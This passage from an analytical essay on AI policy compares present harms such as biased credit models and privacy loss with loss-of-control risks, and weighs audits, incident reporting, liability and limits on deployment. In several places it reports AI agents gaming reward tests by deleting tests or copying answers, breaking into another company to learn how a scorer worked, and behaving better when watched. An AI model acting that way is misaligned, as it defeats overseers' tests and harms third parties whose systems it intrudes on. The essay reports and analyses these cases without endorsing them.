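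In Hoes and Gilardi's third study, one group read only about immediate risks and then rated both immediate and existential risks. The article charts that group's ratings beside the control group's, but its text gives estimated effects only for the existential-risk headlines. Anyone could calculate how reading about immediate risks affected ratings of existential ones, since the researchers have made the data public.

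### The argument over panic in September 2026

The dispute reached Congress again after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed a federal agency modelled on those for aviation and nuclear energy (Hindustan Times, *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*). Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was working on a bill requiring developers to test their models with government experts. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI.

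Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, called this "mass panic" and asked why Congress did not use existing laws. They suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow down because the companies were spending so much. Three days later, Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, urged Congress to rebuild the technical staff it had abolished in 1995, so that members would have their own advice when a new technology alarmed them.

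Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, made the most precise version of this complaint. *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'*, published by Common Dreams, quotes her warning that discussion of "new legal regimes" should not distract from laws already on the books. In *Slippery slop*, a New York Times essay reprinted by an Indian newspaper, Khan listed laws on defective products, negligence and unfair business practices, as well as criminal law. She also wrote that Congress would have to pass new laws, and suggested mandatory testing and independent oversight.

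Broussard contrasted imaginary machines with people being refused mortgages. Khan, by contrast, takes loss of control seriously but objects to waiting for a new statute before acting. She wants officials to use existing laws against the companies whose agents broke into Hugging Face. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed two months later, takes much the same approach.

Most existing laws let a court act only after the damage, which is too late if the damage is permanent. They also depend on officials who want to enforce them. In WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), Khan said that law enforcement against wealthy interests had gone backwards under Trump. Existing law is less useful to the family refused a mortgage than it was in 2021, because federal regulators have since stopped looking for unintended discrimination.

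The September alarm did not stop every law on present harms. Newsom signed California's new worker protections on September 30. In Washington, the alarm produced many proposals but no statute. Madison Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that leading Democrats were again demanding restrictions on AI in late November. Congress had passed neither the privacy bill nor the FRONTIER Act. Both had run into the same dispute over whether federal rules should override stricter state laws, and more attention to either bill's subject would not have settled it.

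## Shared causes and shared remedies

The argument over attention depends on the assumption that work on one group of risks does little for the other. Brauner and Chan, who helped collect signatures for the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, reject that assumption, arguing that present harms and later dangers share two causes. Engineers do not know how to build AI systems that reliably behave as intended, and organisations rush AI into use because they face competition and rarely have to answer for the results.

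Their example of the first cause is software that a health system used to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The software measured need by past spending, and because less had been spent on Black patients, it underestimated how ill they were. For the second cause, they cite the Dutch tax authority, which replaced human judgment with AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty.

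### What a credit model and an agent have in common

Suppose 1,000 people with similar, short credit records apply for a loan. A loan officer interviews them and approves 200, of whom 180 repay and 20 default. The lender trains a model on those 200 files, and the model learns that such people default 10 percent of the time. But the lender wanted to know about all 1,000 applicants, and it doesn't know whether the other 800 would have repaid.

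*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives a way to calculate how much this matters. The approved applicants' odds of default are 20 to 180, or 1 to 9. If the odds for refused applicants are between half and double those for approved applicants with the same file, the refused could default at any rate from 5.3 percent (odds of 1 to 18) to 18.2 percent (odds of 2 to 9). For all 1,000 applicants together, the range is 6.2 to 16.5 percent. Records of more approved borrowers would not narrow that range, and the limit of double is an assumption that somebody has to justify.

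Mansouri also examined 390,644 applications from 2012 to LendingClub, an online lender. Only 53,367 led to loans with a known outcome. Nearly half of all the applications came from people whose recorded credit scores were below the company's minimum, and none of them got a loan. Mansouri compared three models by their average error on the worst 5 percent of cases. A model that gave extra weight to defaults did best among approved borrowers but worst in an estimate for all applicants. The estimate extends patterns from borrowers to people unlike any of them, so the ranking for all applicants may also be wrong. Even so, a lender that tests its models only on past borrowers could easily pick the wrong model.

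*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) reports that testing on approved borrowers can be especially misleading about fairness. Its method estimates how refused applicants would have behaved, but assumes that the recorded data explain the lender's decisions. In the example above, the method would fail if the officer relied on something she noticed in the interviews. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) found that adding such estimates to a model's training data has only "modest potential" to improve the model, and that correcting the test is more promising.

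Suppose a software company trains an agent to repair programs by giving it a point whenever a program passes a set of automatic tests. The software company and the lender make a similar series of mistakes.

1. Each wants something it cannot measure directly. The lender wants to know which of all its applicants would repay, and the software company wants programs that work.
2. Each measures something close to it. The lender uses repayments by the people it approved, and the software company uses test results.
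3. Training improves performance on that measure. The credit model gets better at predicting what people like past borrowers will do, and the agent learns to repeat whatever made the tests pass.
4. Training cannot correct errors that the measure misses. A refused applicant who would have repaid never appears in the lender's records, and a program with a fault that the tests do not cover still earns its point.

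The important difference is that the agent can act on the measure itself. It can repair the program, delete the failing test, or find and copy the expected answers, and earn the same point each way. OpenAI's agents broke into another company to learn how a scorer worked. A credit model only produces a number. Its refusals affect which repayments the lender sees later, so it partly shapes its own evidence, but it does not choose refusals to improve its record.

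This difference affects the repair. A lender can approve some of the people its model would refuse and see whether they repay. It will lose some money, but it may not need to test many people. In an experiment on loans with known outcomes, Mansouri hid many outcomes and then revealed about 16 percent of the hidden ones. Revealing the most informative cases removed a median of 61 percent of the estimated uncertainty, while revealing random cases removed 16 percent. The software company can add tests that the agent has not seen, but a more capable agent is more likely to find those too.

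The two failures therefore have a common cause only in a general sense. The lender measures the right thing, repayment, but in too few people. The health system's software is more like the agent, because the health system measured the wrong thing. Research on better measures could help with all three, but fixing the lender's missing data would do almost nothing to control an agent.

### Harms that add up to a catastrophe

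In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) makes the stronger claim that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. She calls the usual scenario, in which a superintelligent machine causes a sudden disaster, *decisive* risk. In her alternative, *accumulative* risk, many smaller harms weaken society until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

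Her main illustration is set in 2040 and goes roughly as follows.

1. AI causes several kinds of harm at once. These include manipulation, insecure household devices, mass surveillance, unemployment, and violations of rights such as privacy breaches and discriminatory profiling.
2. The harms reinforce one another. For example, governments extend surveillance, citizens resist, governments respond with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken.
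3. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets that were already unstable crash, and riots follow.
4. Distrust and disinformation prevent governments from cooperating. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

Privacy matters a good deal in this chain because surveillance drives the second step. Unfair lending matters much less. A refused mortgage could count as discriminatory profiling, but Kasirzadeh does not explain how it would make a blackout harder to survive.

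The main weakness is that nobody has quantified the links. Kasirzadeh leaves the thresholds for collapse to later work and says researchers still need to build and validate models of the feedback. If each of the four steps has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total chance of the whole chain is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, the total is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. There is no evidence for either total, or for ruling out a much lower one.

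Some critics find the theory too complex to test. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic, and that governments could monitor for early warning signs. That is a good reason to collect data, but it does not show how likely the collapse is. Another objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection helps explain how trouble could spread, but it is a weaker explanation of why recovery would be impossible, since most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

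*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, proposes a shorter chain in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weaker democracies fail to coordinate, and the world then cannot deal with existential threats. The paper calls this about as plausible a route to collapse as AI with the wrong goals, though it concedes that its wider argument about neglected risks needs empirical research. It also criticises estimates of extinction risk for false precision, which may be fair, but its own comparison is not based on measurements either.

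### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power to AI without a sudden shock or a disobedient machine. It argues that governments and markets serve people fairly well partly because people vote and decide what to buy, but more fundamentally because these systems cannot run without people. Wages have made up around 60 percent of the US economy for over a century, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

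If AI does this work better and more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge will lose business to firms that do not. People will then earn less and have less influence as customers. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies will have less reason to please its citizens, much as some oil-rich states do now. It will also need fewer police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders. As AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, and replace some of their friends, culture may change in the same direction.

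Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes reinforce one another, so the usual remedies may backfire. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, for example, they become dependent on it just as it stops depending on them. Even if each AI system follows its instructions throughout, people could end up rich but with little say in the milder outcome, or unable to obtain land, energy or food in the worst one.

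This theory connects the later danger to present uses of AI more than to present harms. Surveillance that needs few staff is a present harm that contributes to that danger. But a lending model would still move decisions from people to software even if its bias were fixed.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both theories include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who organise against it. Some evidence supports him, such as the local votes against data centres and the limits on automated dismissals that California's unions won. The objection is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of the accumulative path allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both the law and public opinion. Jedlička's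 own view is not entirely comforting either, because he expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

Measuring the process is also difficult. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of national income and the share of major corporate decisions made by AI. They admit that researchers lack outside reference points for many of the systems they want to measure. A fall in labour's share could also mean that shareholders, not AI, had gained power.

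Two later papers define the loss more carefully. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers one person with an AI adviser. It defines her loss, judged by her original goals, as what she could have achieved alone minus what she can expect to achieve with the adviser. This definition is clear, but it covers only one of the millions of relationships in a society. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people can depend on AI without losing their influence, and that a loss is permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain that influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue more convincingly that people would lose influence than that the loss would be permanent.

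### Agreeing on a law for different reasons

Legislators can cooperate without settling these disputes. Stix and Maas borrow from constitutional law the idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people support the same measure for different reasons and leave those differences unresolved. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples.

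They suggest four areas where it could work for AI: regulating the publication of research that others might misuse, limiting military AI, protecting public debate from disinformation, and protecting citizens from surveillance and manipulation. A supporter of privacy rights might back limits on surveillance to protect people now, while someone else might back the same limits to stop a future government from fixing its values in place for centuries.

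Stix and Maas also argue from history that divided experts have less influence. They blame a public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers in 2003 for a missed opportunity, and credit scientists who agreed on concrete goals with helping to bring about the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Congress passed its nanotechnology law in the same year as the quarrel, which weakens the first example.

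Brauner and Chan propose more specific remedies: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on AI's social effects. Not every remedy addresses near-term harms and later risks equally. A government that monitors large amounts of computing will find the developers of the most capable models, but not a lender whose scoring model runs on an ordinary server.

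Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can break down when a new question exposes the underlying disagreement, cut short a debate that might have produced a better policy, or be too vague to act on. In The Hill's *The false choice holding up congressional action on AI*, Okezue Bell and Marc Rotenberg call for standards that prevent discrimination, enable auditing and "enforce appropriate use". Almost anyone could agree to the last, because it does not specify which uses are appropriate. The split between Obernolte and Trahan over stricter state laws shows that even a detailed agreement can break down.

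AlgorithmWatch doubts that the two sides can cooperate while some people rank risks by multiplying a small chance of extinction by a vast number of future lives. This method always ranks extinction above present harms. The objection does not apply to the many people who worry about loss of control but do not use this method, such as Sherman, who has never justified his priorities that way.

### Four remedies and three harms

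Several remedies appear in proposals from both sides, but they work differently on each harm.

| Remedy | Refused loan | Privacy breach | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Can find a gap between groups that no single applicant could see | Can check what data a company holds and whether its model repeats them | Can test whether an agent gets round its restrictions |
| Incident reporting | Helps little, because a wrongful refusal looks like any other | Warns people after a leak | Warns victims and other developers, if somebody has noticed |
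| Liability | Compensates an applicant who can prove her case | Pays for the damage but cannot restore the secret | Discourages smaller failures but comes too late for an irreversible one |
| Limits on deployment | Can keep an untested model away from applicants | Can forbid a use, such as naming anonymous writers | Must also cover training and testing |

Audits come closest to helping with all three. Brauner and Chan note that audits have already exposed bias in face recognition and could later detect systems that copy themselves or evade control. But an agent, unlike a credit model, may behave better when it recognises a test, so its auditor needs records of its ordinary work as well as test results.

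Incident reporting suits events that somebody can identify. Every American state requires companies to tell people about certain data breaches, but a broker's lawful sale of the same data is not a breach. In lending, the nearest equivalent to incident reporting is the mortgage data that lenders publish, which can reveal a pattern across thousands of ordinary decisions. For AI agents, New York's 72-hour reporting deadline will help only when the developer knows what has happened. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before OpenAI did, so a good system would also take reports from victims.

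Liability weakens as the possible damage grows, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $1 trillion. But the developer can expect to pay at most 1 percent of its own value, or $10 billion, which is a hundredth of the expected damage. A lender that wrongly refuses a mortgage can nearly always afford the compensation, so the obstacle to holding it liable is proof.

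Limits on deployment can harm the people they are meant to protect. If a regulator blocks a new credit model, applicants go back to older scores and human loan officers, which may be worse for people with short credit histories. The case for limits is stronger when an agent has evaded its restrictions, because the public can usually wait for a new model. But a ban on release would not have prevented the 2026 incidents, because they happened during training and testing.

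### Where the two still compete

Even a shared remedy needs separate money and staff. In one review of OpenAI's agents, METR used free computing credits worth more than eight times Colorado's first-year budget for enforcing its law on automated decisions. If a state had a single fund for AI audits, one investigation of a frontier developer could use up the money needed to check hundreds of lenders.

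The skills differ too. A fair-lending examiner has to understand default rates, business justifications and discrimination law, while someone investigating an escaped agent has to understand network security and read long records of the agent's actions. Some methods overlap. Kasirzadeh points out that researchers developed ways to explain a model's decisions partly to find unfairness, and that these led to methods for studying the inner workings of more advanced models. The Bank of England researchers who looked for race inside a language model used techniques of this kind. But few people have both sets of skills, and an agency that hires only one type of expert will tend to miss the problems the other would find.

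Fairness testing also conflicts with privacy, and the loss of privacy is one of the present harms. An auditor cannot compare how a model treats different racial groups without knowing, or guessing, each applicant's race. American lenders collect this information for mortgages, but federal rules generally bar them from asking for it on other loans. Regulators have therefore estimated race from surnames and addresses, which produces errors and creates sensitive information about people who never disclosed it. Some states now restrict such estimates.

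A lender could give its applicant data to an outside auditor, who would report only the totals for each group. The underwriters would never see an applicant's race, but the auditor would hold a list of names, races and financial histories that a thief or an agent looking for data could steal. A legislature that wants both fair lending and privacy has to decide who may keep such a list, for how long, and what happens if it leaks.
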